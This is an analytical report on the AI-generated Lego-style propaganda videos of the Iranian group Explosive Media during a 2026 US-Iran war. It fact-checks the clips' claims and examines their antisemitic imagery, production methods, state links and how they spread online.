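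Baqaei's objection holds only if Bravo was in the other province. Trump said the Americans staged activity at seven locations to mislead the search parties, so contradictory reports of the airman's position are to be expected.

Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency, said at the end of April that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, according to Arab News' *Iran’s highly enriched uranium most likely still at Isfahan site* (2026). Lederer's *Iran’s Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is at the Isfahan Site* (2026) includes Grossi's caution that the agency had not inspected the site since June 2025. Grossi's estimate makes a successful theft unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that someone in Washington hoped to combine a rescue with a raid. No direct evidence of that has appeared. The version of the story in which no airman was lost is false.

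The story still spread in the United States. A partisan TikTok commentator who posts as @newswithsteph told her viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far". She credited the animators with breaking the story that the mission "wasn't a rescue mission at all but a special ops mission for uranium". Baqaei, a government spokesman, had raised the same theory at a press conference, but only as a possibility.

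A similar post said Iran had hit the transport planes on the ground while special forces were trying to secure the uranium. MEAWW's *Fact Check* concluded that the post "mixes real and false". The uranium at Isfahan and the wrecked planes were real, but the raid that connected them was conjecture.

### Gulf power stations and airports

As the war went on, the clips increasingly showed specific places in the Gulf states, with Iranian missiles completely destroying recognisable power stations, airports and industrial sites. The BBC reported that most of these places had suffered only limited damage. It did not go through them one by one, so its report does not establish how badly Iran hit any particular site. It reported no answer from Mr Explosive on this point. The Jerusalem Post also counts successful strikes on key locations in Israel and on US forces among the clips' inaccuracies.

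Cartoons normally exaggerate, and some of the exaggeration could deceive nobody. Every American viewer knows that Iranian missiles did not hit the White House, as they do in one video. The clip about a power station in the Gulf is more likely to mislead, because it adds a false result to a true report of an attack. Few viewers in the United States would know the station's condition, and they may well have read that Iran was attacking the region.

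More realistic fakes also exaggerated Iran's military success. On 28 February Iran struck the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, and the next day the state-linked Tehran Times posted an AI-generated image that overstated the damage. An AI video of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire briefly fooled Trump, until a general told him the ship was unharmed. The Lego-style clip of 7 March also ends with a burning American carrier. It is less likely to be mistaken for real footage, but it gives the same impression of how the war was going.

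### Epstein, cannibals and Israeli control

The clips also make claims about why the war began, which are harder to test than claims about a building. The claim that Trump went to war to distract people from the Epstein files rests mostly on timing, since the war began four weeks after the largest release. But the files had been in the news for months, so a war on almost any date that winter would have closely followed some Epstein news. The quarrel with Iran was also much older. American and Israeli aircraft had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, five months before Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish the files. Trump may have welcomed the distraction, but nothing in the clips or in the group's answers shows that he went to war to create it.

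Mr Explosive's remark about cannibals, a subject he brought up himself, is based on the theory that the files connect the Trump administration with cannibalism. The BBC found no credible evidence for the theory, which is the least defensible of the group's claims.

The claim that Israel controls Trump has some basis in fact. The United States and Israel went to war together, their forces cooperated closely, and Netanyahu said publicly that Israel had helped with the airman's rescue. How much influence Israel has over American policy is an ordinary political question. Narges Bajoghli, the specialist on Iranian media, told To Vima that the clips used conversations "already happening on both the left and right".

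The dog-walking video and the chorus about dying for Israel, both of which Common Dreams reported, suggest that Israel controlled the United States, which goes well beyond one ally persuading another. American soldiers took their orders from their own government, and Trump made large decisions himself, such as the April truce.

The two explanations don't fit together well. If Trump started the war to bury the files, it was his own scheme, while the leash implies that it was Netanyahu's. A viewer can reconcile them by supposing that Israel was blackmailing Trump, but the clips contain no evidence for that either.

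Some of the Iranian propaganda refers to real events, including the bombing of a school in Minab and several well-documented episodes in American history. The White House's response that the propaganda "clearly has no basis in reality" is therefore too sweeping.

### Real victims in the same sequence

The clips about victims rely heavily on real events. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. American soldiers abused detainees at Abu Ghraib, and photographs of the abuse led to courts martial. The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Al Jazeera mentions Black Americans in chains in one of these sequences, and the BBC saw a clip with George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer killed in 2020. The clip shows Floyd under the officer's boot, although the officer used his knee. A jury convicted the officer of murder.

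The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 was real, but the clips simplify it. By showing a missile labeled "For Flight 655," they present it as a deliberate crime that calls for revenge. The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, and the United States later paid compensation to the families without admitting liability.

The order of the figures also matters. In the video that RT shared and 404 Media described, a viewer who knows a little history will readily accept the American Indian and the boy in Hiroshima, and the Minab schoolgirl if they have followed the news. The girl on Epstein's island and Qasem Soleimani come last. By then the viewer has agreed several times in a row, and each figure strikes the same pose, so it takes some effort to notice that a private criminal's victim and an Iranian general belong to different arguments.

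One clip can lend credibility to another in the same way. Someone who looks up Flight 655 after watching a clip will find that the group told the truth about something American schools rarely teach. It is reasonable to trust the group a little more for that, but it is not evidence that the airman was captured, because the group could find the airliner's story in any encyclopedia and had to invent the capture. The TikTok commentator reasoned this way when she called the videos "shockingly accurate so far", treating their record as a reason to believe the next instalment.

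The false claims can also discredit the true ones. A viewer who learns that the capture never happened may start to doubt the claim about the school, which makes a blanket denial like the White House's more believable.

### What the clips leave out

In her essay for the Middle East Institute, NUS, Sima Aghazadeh objected to omissions in the clips. The largest and most recent concerns the protests across Iran between December 2025 and February 2026, up to the start of the war, when security forces killed large numbers of protesters.

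Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of more than ten. The Iranian government published a figure of 3,117 in January. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a monitoring group based in the United States, reports at least 7,000 civilian deaths, according to the BBC. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in London, published a figure of more than 36,500, which it attributed to leaked official documents and which remains unconfirmed. The agency's number is the safest to use because it is a minimum from a group that documents individual deaths. Even the government's count is many times the number killed at the Minab school.

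Mr Explosive told the BBC that the protests were a "coup" funded by Trump. If he believes this, omitting the dead protesters is consistent, because he would see them as on the enemy's side. He offered no proof, and foreign money would not justify shooting thousands of people. In the clip with George Floyd, Iran is "standing here for everyone your system ever wronged", where "your" leaves out the people Iran's own system has wronged.

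The other striking omission is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. On 8 January 2020 the Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at the airliner minutes after it took off from Tehran and killed all 176 people on board, most of them Iranians or people of Iranian descent. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted it and blamed human error.

The shooting down of Flight 752 closely resembles that of Flight 655. In both cases a nervous crew mistook a civilian aircraft for a threat during a confrontation between Iran and the United States. Flight 752 is also connected to the clips through Soleimani. Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq that night to avenge him, and its air defences were expecting retaliation when the airliner took off. A history of the two countries that includes Soleimani and Flight 655 but not Flight 752 leaves out a closely related event.

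None of this makes the clips' account of Hiroshima or Abu Ghraib untrue. It does undermine their claim to speak for victims in general.

### The charge of antisemitism

Critics who agree on little else have accused the videos of antisemitism. To Vima calls the memes timely and striking but also "often, antisemitic". The Jerusalem Post says antisemitic tropes appear in most of the group's videos, though it gives no count. HonestReporting, a pro-Israel group that campaigns against media coverage it considers hostile, objects to "antisemitic tropes about Jewish control of American foreign policy". It complained that The New Yorker and New York Magazine had admired the clips' style and neglected their message.

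Kelsey Atherton, the think-tank editor, made the same charge from the opposite political direction, in an article scathing about Trump and his war. Besides the link between Minab and Epstein, Atherton saw in the Iranian videos a heavy emphasis on missiles and revenge weapons, and "a cartoonish antisemitism", by which Atherton meant that the clips attribute ordinary hawkishness to supernatural evil.

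Atherton also described the videos' message to American soldiers and voters charitably as an appeal to class war, in which poor men die for the schemes of rich ones, and uncharitably as an attempt to use antisemitism to get soldiers to quit and to weaken support at home. The chorus about dying for Israel fits both descriptions, since it attacks the powerful and names a foreign Jewish state as the power behind them.

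The case rests mainly on three images, and they are not equally strong evidence.

**Netanyahu drinking blood.** In twelfth-century England, a monk accused the Jews of Norwich of murdering a Christian boy in a religious ritual. Similar stories spread across Europe and came to include the claim that Jews used children's blood, which historians call the blood libel. It led to massacres and executions over several centuries, and the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* revived it in the 1930s. Cartoonists give all sorts of warlike leaders bloody hands, and 404 Media mentions an Iranian video in which Trump drowns in a river of blood. But showing Netanyahu drinking blood is much closer to the blood libel, especially because the series is about murdered schoolchildren and its spokesman also talks of cannibals.

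**The puppet master.** *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery first published in Russia in 1903, claimed to record a secret Jewish plan to rule the world through governments, banks and newspapers. Nazi propaganda illustrated the idea with a Jewish figure working the strings of Allied leaders. Explosive Media may not have made the clips in which Netanyahu pulls America's strings, because other Iranian accounts used the same theme. Iran's embassy in the Netherlands, for example, shared a *Toy Story* imitation in which Netanyahu is a boy and Trump is his favourite doll. The leash and the line about dying for Israel express much the same idea.

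The image of the devil beside Netanyahu also has an ugly history, because medieval Christians often portrayed Jews as servants of Satan. But the devil also sits beside Trump, who is not Jewish, and recalls Iran's old "Great Satan" slogan about the United States. The devil alone would be weak evidence of antisemitism. He matters more as part of Atherton's broader point about supernatural evil.

### The group's reply

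Mr Explosive told the BBC, "Our videos are not antisemitic; our videos are anti-Zionist." Zionism is the movement for a Jewish national home that led to the founding of Israel, and anti-Zionists oppose Israel as a Jewish state. He said the image of Netanyahu drinking blood highlights the "atrocities committed by him".

Part of the charge of antisemitism can be answered. Netanyahu leads a country that was bombing Iran, so hostile cartoons of him are no more suspect in themselves than hostile cartoons of Trump. The lyrics journalists have quoted attack Israel and Netanyahu by name and do not mention Jews. A clip of missiles flying towards Tel Aviv is crude war propaganda, and it can be explained without assuming prejudice against Jews.

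The reply does not address the choice of images. Applying the classic images of Jew-hatred to Israel is antisemitic under two rival definitions that disagree about much else. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's 2016 definition is popular with governments, but its critics say it stifles criticism of Israel. A group of scholars wrote the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (2021) as an alternative, and it says that opposing Zionism is not in itself antisemitic. So even under the Jerusalem Declaration, the standard more favourable to Mr Explosive, a video can be both anti-Zionist and antisemitic.

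His intentions are harder to judge. An Iranian animator may have learned the image of the bloodthirsty tyrant from local cartoons and know nothing of the Norwich blood libel, but Explosive Media's knowledge of Western culture makes that defence harder to accept. He also explained what the blood stood for and defended it, rather than claiming ignorance or saying that somebody else had made the video, which makes this the strongest evidence against Explosive Media. The video could have made the same point about atrocities by showing blood on Netanyahu's hands.

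## How the clips were made and who was behind them

Explosive Media has talked more freely to journalists about its aims and its youth than about its software and money. Its statements cover only some of the steps in making a clip, and the rest are inferred from the finished films.

### From news event to finished clip

The group makes its videos in "real time" and releases them soon after major developments in the war, according to the BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. The film about the airman, for example, was already out when the BBC questioned Mr Explosive about it roughly a week after the shootdown. The group may also take suggestions. Max Lesser, the analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in RFE/RL's *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes* that sympathetic Americans were "apparently" telling the makers what to put in their next video. That would help explain how a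 team in Tehran keeps up with American jokes, though Lesser gave no example.

Next, someone turns the event into an argument and writes the lyrics. The group's spokesman told Al Jazeera that Trump often calls his opponents losers, "so we flipped it" for "L.O.S.E.R." Other clips also use Trump's words against him. They recall his promises to stay out of new wars and to help working-class Americans, then accuse him of betrayal. It is not known whether the group uses a chatbot to help with the lyrics.

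The visuals are the least documented part of how the clips were made. AI video generators usually produce short shots. At eight seconds a shot, a two-minute clip would need at least 15, and a fast-cut music video would need many more. Because the software generates each shot separately, a character's face and clothes tend to change from one shot to the next. Video makers usually deal with this by designing the character once as a still image and giving the generator that image with every new instruction. Explosive Media probably does something similar, since its Trump stays recognisable from scene to scene.

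The toy style makes this much easier. A Lego-like figure has a fixed body, simple hands, a printed face and solid hair, so the software has few details to get wrong. The stiff movement that spoils a realistic AI human looks right on a toy. Mr Explosive gave the BBC a different reason for the style, saying that Lego "is a world language". Both reasons may be true, but the technical one may have mattered more to a small team in a hurry.

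Sources disagree slightly about the music. Tabriz (2026) writes in *Lego Propaganda*, an article for the exile news site IranWire, that the videos use "a range of Western songs", while Al Jazeera describes custom lyrics and rap beats. Sima Aghazadeh, in an essay for the Middle East Institute, NUS, calls one soundtrack an AI-generated diss track. The group most likely generates new songs in Western styles. It has accounts on Spotify and SoundCloud and says it earns money from licensing its music, which would be difficult if others owned the songs.

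Finally, someone chooses the usable shots, cuts them to the beat, adds captions and uploads the video. This is also an inference. A generator may return several bad versions of a shot for each good one, so choosing among them probably takes much of the working day.

None of these accounts names the software. Aghazadeh writes of "simple, off‑the‑shelf AI models and consumer apps", but she is describing Iran's whole online campaign, including embassy posts. Tabriz mentions Google's video generator Veo 3 in connection with fake battle footage from the twelve-day war of June 2025. Other networks linked to the Islamic Republic spread that footage, so it is not evidence of how the Lego-style clips were made. The big American AI companies do not officially serve customers in Iran, so the group would need a way round their restrictions, a Chinese service, or a model it could run on its own computers.

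### The team and its speed

Mr Explosive told the BBC that fewer than ten people make the clips, and VICE News, which also interviewed the group, gives the same figure. Al Jazeera reported a team of ten, all aged between 19 and 25. Tabriz repeats the ages from an interview in The New Yorker. All these figures come from the group, whose spokesman appeared in silhouette for the BBC, and they have not been independently confirmed. It is also unclear whether the team includes the presenters of the Persian videos.

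The group told The New Yorker that it could produce a two-minute video in under 24 hours. Tabriz reports an output of at least two videos a week, while The Jerusalem Post describes the group as publishing "nearly daily". The lower figure better fits Ars Technica's count of more than a dozen clips between 7 March and 10 April, which works out at two to three a week. The higher figure may include Persian material or reposts.

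A team of this size could plausibly make each film in a day using generative AI. Darren Linvill, who directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told RTÉ that such content would have taken weeks until recently. Conventional animators have to build, pose and light every scene. Generative AI removes most of that work but not the writing, so the quality of a clip now depends much more on the script.

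The ceasefire clip came out even faster. The group was already finishing it when Trump announced the truce. The BBC reports that the group published one video about the ceasefire before any official announcement.

Somebody in the Iranian government could have tipped the group off, or the group could have sensibly gambled that Trump would back down. His threats were public, the TACO joke was already familiar, and the red-button scene would have suited a film about an American attack just as well. If he had gone ahead with the bombing, the animators would have lost a day's work and probably reused half the shots. The timing is therefore weak evidence of inside knowledge, unless someone can show that the clip contained terms of the truce that were not yet public.

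### Are the clips slopaganda?

Journalists quickly settled on the word "slopaganda" for the clips. The word combines "slop" and "propaganda" and comes from a philosophy paper of the same name. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard, 2025) defines it as unwanted AI-generated content that people spread "in order to manipulate beliefs to achieve political ends".

Explosive Media uses AI to make the Lego-style clips and is open about their political purpose. It described its members to VICE News as "guerrilla soldiers in the propaganda war".

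"Unwanted" fits less well. The Seattle Medium quotes a Threads user who greeted a new clip as "another banger", and people who follow a group on Spotify clearly want its songs. Many viewers first saw the clips because an algorithm put them in their feeds, so the clips might be unwanted in the sense of "unsolicited", like junk mail, but so is most of what people see on TikTok.

The paper also applies a stricter test than its one-sentence definition suggests. It concludes that two cases from the 2024 American election don't count as slopaganda: Trump's AI images implying that Taylor Swift had endorsed him, and Elon Musk's post of a fake Kamala Harris voice. Both were one-off acts that relied on the poster's huge audience, whereas slopaganda, on this view, consists of a large number of supposedly informative items "distributed in a targeted way". One of the paper's examples of scale is the 3,000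 local news stories that News Corp Australia was reportedly producing with AI every week. The paper uses "targeting" to mean fitting the message to a person's location, personality or past behaviour online, unlike a newspaper, which looks the same to every reader.

By that test, Explosive Media is closer to the newspaper. It makes a few clips a week, and everyone sees the same ones. It does aim some of them at particular groups. In one video, it assures the Lebanese that Iran's Revolutionary Guard will not abandon them. Others are meant for American liberals, and Lesser was surprised to find rainbow imagery in propaganda for a government that he calls "extremely anti-gay". The group also reportedly chooses its music to suit the age group it hopes to reach. But advertisers divided audiences this way long before generative AI, and the paper distinguishes such market segmentation from messages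 made for individuals. Nobody has reported that Explosive Media sends different versions of a clip to different people.

Two of the paper's three authors, Alfano and Klincewicz, nevertheless apply the word to the clips. Their April 2026 article, republished by Interaksyon as *Slopaganda wars*, calls the Lego videos "just the latest example". It defines slopaganda more loosely, as AI slop that serves propagandistic purposes, and counts the manipulation of emotions, attention and memory as well as beliefs. The looser definition matters for cartoons because, the article argues, a viewer may come away associating the real Trump with evil even though nobody thinks that a plastic Trump is plotting with a plastic Satan.

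The article's other examples include a video that Trump posted in October 2025, in which he flies a fighter jet and dumps faeces on protesters. A few months earlier, the paper had excluded this kind of case, a single post by someone with an enormous audience. The authors' slides from May 2026 still call their definition "tentative". In the slides, "scope" means audience size, whereas in the paper it meant the tailoring of content to different audiences. The Lego-style clips easily qualify on audience size but barely on tailoring.

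So the clips count as slopaganda under the looser 2026 definition, which has become the common meaning, but not under the test the paper applied in 2025. Oxford University Press made "slopaganda" its Word of the Year for 2026.

Emma Briant, an expert on propaganda, told the BBC that the word is too weak to convey the power of such "highly sophisticated" content. In her view, authoritarian governments used to struggle to make "culturally appropriate" material for Western audiences. AI tools now help them do it because the tools were trained largely on Western data.

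Briant's objection works against the everyday meaning of slop, which suggests something shoddy. It is weaker against the paper's meaning, in which slop is unwanted rather than badly made, so even a polished film can qualify. The clips are also both cheap to make and carefully written. Marc Owen Jones, who researches media analytics at Northwestern University in Qatar, praised their detail and told Al Jazeera that "there's actually a narrative". A team that no longer spends weeks on animation can spend its time on the story. Briant is right that readers would not expect this from something called "slop", but what the clips are called does not determine how powerful they are.

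Tine Munk, a cyber warfare expert at Nottingham Trent University, prefers the term "defensive memetic warfare". It avoids implying carelessness, but "defensive" is how the makers see themselves, and the film title "One Vengeance for All" doesn't fit that description well.

### What the group has said about its money

The group has always called itself independent. The Seattle Medium quotes its spokesman as saying it has "no government. No military. No state TV." Its more detailed statements have changed over time:

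- 9 April: The Associated Press published the group's claim that it received no funding at all. Its members were "just a group of friends working voluntarily" who used their own laptops and paid for their own internet, according to McNeil (2026), in *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative*.
- 11 or 12 April: Mr Explosive first denied working for the Iranian government, then admitted to the BBC that it was a "customer". The Jerusalem Post dates the podcast to the Saturday, and The Asia Business Daily's *Iran Is My Client"... Man Behind Anti-American 'Lego' Videos Speaks Out* dates the interview to the Sunday.
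- 17 April: The spokesman told Al Jazeera that Iranian media, including some state-affiliated outlets, sometimes bought finished videos for broadcast. Because the group made the content first and sold it afterwards, he said, its "independence is fully preserved".
- 30 November: In an interview with CGTN, China's English-language state broadcaster, a member said that the group earned money by selling and licensing music. He also said that someone in the US military gave it part of a monthly salary, according to Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), a report by a Persian-language news site.

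The claim of 9 April is very hard to reconcile with the admission two or three days later, because a government that is a customer normally pays. The payments might have been for older Persian videos rather than the Lego-style clips, but the group did not make that distinction when it told the Associated Press that it had no connection to the government.

The explanation to Al Jazeera is more plausible. Television stations everywhere buy material from small producers without controlling them, and a loyal group could well make a film on its own initiative and then sell it to state television. But the explanation leaves out what Mr Explosive had already told the BBC in Instagram messages before the interview, that Iranian officials directly commissioned his operation for multiple projects. Under a commission, the customer requests the film before the producer makes it, whereas the spokesman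 described to Al Jazeera a group that made films first and then sold them.

Both accounts may be true of different projects. The BBC does not identify the commissioned projects, which may not have involved Lego figures. Still, the commissions are the most damaging evidence about the group's independence, because the group itself disclosed them. They show that officials sometimes gave the group work, but not that officials ordered any particular clip, wrote any lyrics or approved the films before release.

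Mr Explosive did not seem embarrassed. He told the BBC that it was "honourable to work for the homeland". A supporter of the Islamic Republic could see a wartime state contract as a compliment, even if it may discredit the producer with Western journalists.

There is good reason to doubt the claim about the American donor. Gooya News reports no evidence from the group to support it, and an American soldier who sent money to Iran would risk serious legal trouble. The story also fits the message the group has aimed at American soldiers in its clips since March, that their leaders are betraying them. RRM Canada notes that the group asks for donations in cryptocurrency, so a foreign donor is technically possible.

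The group's politics are clearer than its finances. In a July interview published in *Iran’s Lego team* (Thoma, 2026), a Greek activist asked its members what they disliked about the Iranian government. They replied that they did not discuss internal criticisms with foreign audiences, and attributed their success to God's grace and to the "power and legacy of our martyred leader", meaning Khamenei. A state employee might answer like this, but so might a sincere believer, or anyone who has to go on living in Tehran, so the answers are little help in working out who employs the group.

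### Internet access during the blackout

Mahsa Alimardani, a director at the human rights organisation WITNESS who works on AI video evidence, judges the group by its internet access rather than by what it says about itself. Iran was under a severe internet shutdown, and making and uploading these videos requires a good connection. She told the Associated Press that anyone with that much bandwidth is "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime".

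The group's claim that it worked on its own laptops strengthens her argument. If it did, it probably relied on a remote service, because ordinary laptops are poorly suited to generating polished video. It would then have needed an internet connection throughout production to send instructions and fetch each shot, as well as for the final upload.

Mr Explosive told the BBC that he could speak to it despite the shutdown because the government had granted him "journalist internet". The group therefore probably did not depend on other ways round the shutdown. Some Iranians use smuggled satellite terminals, at the risk of prison, and a friend abroad could have generated or posted the films. The group may still have paid its own bills, as it told the Associated Press, but the connection it used was not for sale to most Iranians.

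The state therefore gave the group a privilege it denied to most of the population. The government could presumably withdraw it, so the group had a strong reason not to displease the authorities. RTÉ likewise thought that the group needed at least the state's tolerance. But the state may have permitted the group's work without directing it, since a government that wants lively propaganda may do best to give talented supporters a connection and leave them alone. Alimardani's phrase "unofficially cooperating" fits both that arrangement and one in which the group took orders from the state.

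She also argued that the clips' fluency in American culture shows that the "meme war" comes from institutions that know what the American public knows. Iran has spent decades on propaganda aimed abroad, but cultural knowledge is much weaker evidence than bandwidth. Young people anywhere can learn American jokes from the internet, and if Briant is right about the Western data in AI tools, the software supplies some of that fluency.

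The style may be slight evidence that the videos did not come from a traditional state studio, since such studios' older work was solemn. In Equator's *Everything is Shock and Awesome*, a scholar of the Revolutionary Guard's media argues that the new videos travel in ways that "no amount of institutional pushing could achieve". But a state body could hire younger people, so the change in style is better evidence that the makers are younger than that they work outside the state.

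### The presenter and Saeed Jalili

RRM Canada has published the most specific evidence. Its argument concerns one man and has four steps.

The same male presenter appears in more than twenty of the Persian videos on Explosive Media's Telegram channel, beginning with its earliest posts in June 2025. RRM Canada concludes that he is likely to be involved in production. He regularly presents the group's Persian videos, but that doesn't establish that he helped animate the Lego-style clips.

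The second step was to name the presenter and link him to the Lego-style clips. On 17 March 2026, an Instagram post of one such clip, made for Iran's end-of-year celebrations, listed as a collaborator a man who, according to the report, "strongly resembles" the presenter. Instagram requires a collaborator's approval, so whoever controlled the account agreed to be listed. That could mean he helped make the clip, or only that he wanted it on his own profile, where a collaborative post also appears. The identification rests on a resemblance, and the report spells his surname one letter differently from the account name in its own screenshot, probably by mistake.

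Third, the named man was on Saeed Jalili's social media team during the 2024 presidential election and kept appearing on Jalili's official accounts afterwards. Jalili, a hardline politician and former nuclear negotiator, lost that election. He represents the supreme leader on the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates Iran's defence and foreign policy.

According to RRM Canada, the man appeared on Jalili's Telegram account in June 2025 and told its subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media. If so, he linked himself to the group, and the resemblance hardly matters. RRM Canada also thinks Jalili or his associates probably agreed to this use of the account, which is reasonable if his staff were running it.

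The dates don't match. The note that supports the June 2025 referral cites an Instagram post from 22 December 2024 and a Telegram post from 15 January 2025, but according to the same report, Explosive Media didn't open its accounts until 25 June 2025.

RRM Canada may have cited the wrong posts, in which case readers cannot use the note to check the most important link in the argument. Or the posts may be right and the group older than RRM Canada thinks. The BBC also says that Explosive Media's videos first appeared in early 2025, which supports the second explanation. If so, the group's connection with Jalili's team would go back almost to its beginnings, and the case against its independence would be stronger than under RRM Canada's chronology.

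Even with the dates corrected, the connections lead to the media team of one politician, Jalili, and do not show that he paid for or requested any of the clips. A young man who worked on a campaign and later joined a propaganda group might still have his former patron's backing, or might only share his views. Jalili also does not represent the whole Iranian state. He lost the presidency to Masoud Pezeshkian, whose views differ from his, and he holds his position through the supreme leader's office rather than the elected government.

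RRM Canada says in its summary that it has "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state, but in its assessment of the group it says only that a link to Jalili is "likely". The evidence supports only the second wording. Canada's government is openly hostile to Iran's, but the report relies on public posts, so other researchers can check its argument without having to trust Canadian intelligence.

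Some journalists go further than RRM Canada. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* calls Explosive Media "IRGC-linked", referring to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Lesser told RFE/RL that the Guard, its volunteer militia the Basij and the intelligence ministry all run influence operations, but he did not attribute the Lego-style clips to any of them. He placed the makers in a "gray zone" of civilians who support the government and work partly or wholly on their own. He said it remains unclear whether they take orders from Tehran or make films that the government then distributes.

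Explosive Media had a government customer, a government internet connection and, very probably, a member from a senior politician's media team. It is therefore fair to call the group state-linked, but there is not yet proof that the state ran it. Payment records or messages ordering a particular clip would settle the question Lesser left open.

### Rival claims of authorship

Naharnet and Adnkronos credited the disputed first clip of 7 March to the state-run institute Revayat-e Fath, but Tabriz says Explosive Media claims the film as its own. She calls it "Narrative of Conquest", which in Persian is *Revayat-e Fath* (also translatable as "Narrative of Victory"). The film and the institute therefore have the same name, and reporters may have mistaken the title for a credit.

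This makes the group's claim more believable, though an institute might also put its own name on a film. Tabriz's chronology is also unreliable here. It dates the group's announcement on X, made after YouTube had removed the film, to 27 February, the day before the war began, presumably in error for 27 March.

On 18 July, however, The New York Post reported that a nurse in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, was making viral Lego-style videos that praised Iran and mocked the United States. Two Israeli news sites picked up the story and extended it to the Iranian Lego videos in general. mako's *נחשף מי עומד מאחורי סרטוני תעמולת הלגו האיראניים* (2026) announces in its headline who is behind "the Iranian Lego propaganda videos", and NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026) makes much the same claim in Russian.

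The details support a narrower claim, that the nurse makes Lego-style videos. He calls himself a "Lego journalist" and has about 180,000 followers on his own accounts, chiefly on Instagram and TikTok. He had already told RT in April that he made such videos, so he was not hiding it. NEWSru.co.il's report includes no response from Explosive Media and nothing that connects him to the group's Telegram channel, Persian presenters or Tehran office. Because he lives in Wisconsin, he also would not have needed the Iranian government's permission to use the internet.

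NEWSru.co.il credits the nurse with a video about an attempt on the life of Laura Loomer, a far-right American commentator, and another celebrating the death of Senator Lindsey Graham. The Jerusalem Post attributes Lego-style videos on the same two subjects to Explosive Media. The nurse and the group may have worked together, one may have reposted the other's videos, or they may have separately made videos about events in the news that week. One of the news organisations may also have named the wrong maker.

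The nurse is very unlikely to have secretly made the whole series. Explosive Media was publishing in Persian long before the Lego-style clips became famous, and its spokesman gave interviews as part of a team in Tehran both before and after The New York Post's story. The nurse seems to be one of several independent makers who adopted the style, and perhaps an occasional partner of the group. Journalists took videos made by one person in the American Midwest for the work of an Iranian propaganda group, so the look of a clip proves little about its origin.

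## How the clips reached millions of views

Few people had watched Explosive Media's Persian videos, so the group had hardly any foreign audience when it switched to English in March 2026. It gained one largely because other accounts posted copies of its clips. These accounts belonged to the Iranian and Russian states, as well as to television channels, political commentators and private users with no known connection to either state.

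### From Telegram outwards

The early clip in which Trump wakes in a cold sweat has the best-documented launch. Graphika traced it to the group's Telegram channel. Within an hour of its posting there, Russia's state-linked RT and Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard, had reposted it. RT's copy drew 850,000 views on X.

According to Tabriz, the group's Telegram videos usually reappeared on the two outlets' X accounts within an hour. The detailed figures cover only one clip, so it is unclear how often the outlets reposted videos that fast. Their speed also doesn't prove that anyone had told them about the videos in advance, since an editor who follows a Telegram channel can repost a video in minutes.

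RRM Canada reported a similar pattern for the 7 March clip. It said that RT and Iran Radio PS, an Iranian state radio account, both promoted the clip on X in its first 12 hours, although the post it cites for the radio account is on Instagram. These early reposts mattered because a Telegram channel mostly reaches its subscribers, and few English speakers had reason to subscribe to this one.

Nobody has published the full route of any one clip, but other clips show how the videos tended to spread next. The group opened a TikTok account after its first success, and the clips soon drew more views on TikTok than on any other platform RRM Canada measured. On X, large independent accounts took over from the state broadcasters in spreading the clips. Forbes reported at the end of March that one repost by a Brazilian user with nearly 400,000 followers had drawn 2.5 million views, about three times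 as many as RT's repost. The group's own most popular Instagram post had just over 260,000. The Brazilian user's repost had more than six views per follower, so X had probably shown it to many people who did not follow the account.

Broadcasters with no sympathy for Iran also spread the clips. GB News, a right-leaning British channel, posted the 7 March clip on TikTok and captioned it as propaganda from Iranian state television, but the post still drew many views. In the United States, Ben Meiselas presented a selection of the clips on MeidasTouch, a commentary channel hostile to Trump. The Malaysian reform group Aliran then republished his programme for its readers in *Iran's viral Lego animations challenge Trump's narrative*.

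By April the clips had spread beyond political media. The lead singer of the American rock band The Strokes told the audience at the Coachella festival that he had wanted to bring his laptop and show them one, according to Tabriz. Anti-Trump protesters used images from the clips at the "No Kings" marches.

Iranian embassies reposted the clips throughout. Anyone can buy a blue verification badge on X, so Eurovision News Spotlight, a verification project of European public broadcasters, confirmed that the embassy accounts were genuine by checking them against a list on the foreign ministry's website. An embassy's repost is poor evidence of who made a video, because the embassies also shared work by people with no connection to Iran. One embassy reposted a parody by Snicklink, a German comedy creator, in which Trump sings about the blockade. Snicklink responded with a sketch in which Trump complains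 that the embassy was not supposed to publish the parody.

The group's own following also grew. Small Wars Journal noted that the group was posting teasers for its next videos by May, which makes sense only if an audience was waiting for them.

### Why the clips suited recommendation feeds

TikTok, Instagram and X fill much of a user's feed with posts from accounts the user does not follow. The details differ and change often, but all three show a new post to some users, record whether they watch to the end, replay it, comment or share it, and show it more widely if they do. An unknown group in Tehran can therefore reach millions of people if the first few thousand don't swipe past.

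The toy style helps in the first second, when most people decide whether to keep watching, because viewers recognise a Lego figure at once, even with the sound off. Many adults also know the look from *The Lego Movie* and its sequels, as To Vima pointed out. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, thought this familiarity made viewers less wary just as the political message arrived. The political scientist Daniel Butler argued that toy bricks made war "less graphic" and "more shareable". Tabriz quotes both. People will send a friend a clip of a plastic backpack in plastic rubble, but a realistic film of a bombed classroom would repel many viewers and might break a platform's rules on violence.

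Rap also suits the format because it fits a lot of argument into two minutes, and a rhymed insult is easy to remember and quote. It is one of the most popular genres in the United States, the country the group wanted to reach. Word In Black (2026), an American news site run by a group of Black-owned publishers, described the clips as using hip-hop and anti-Trump humour to reach people already worn out by inflation, politics and fear of war.

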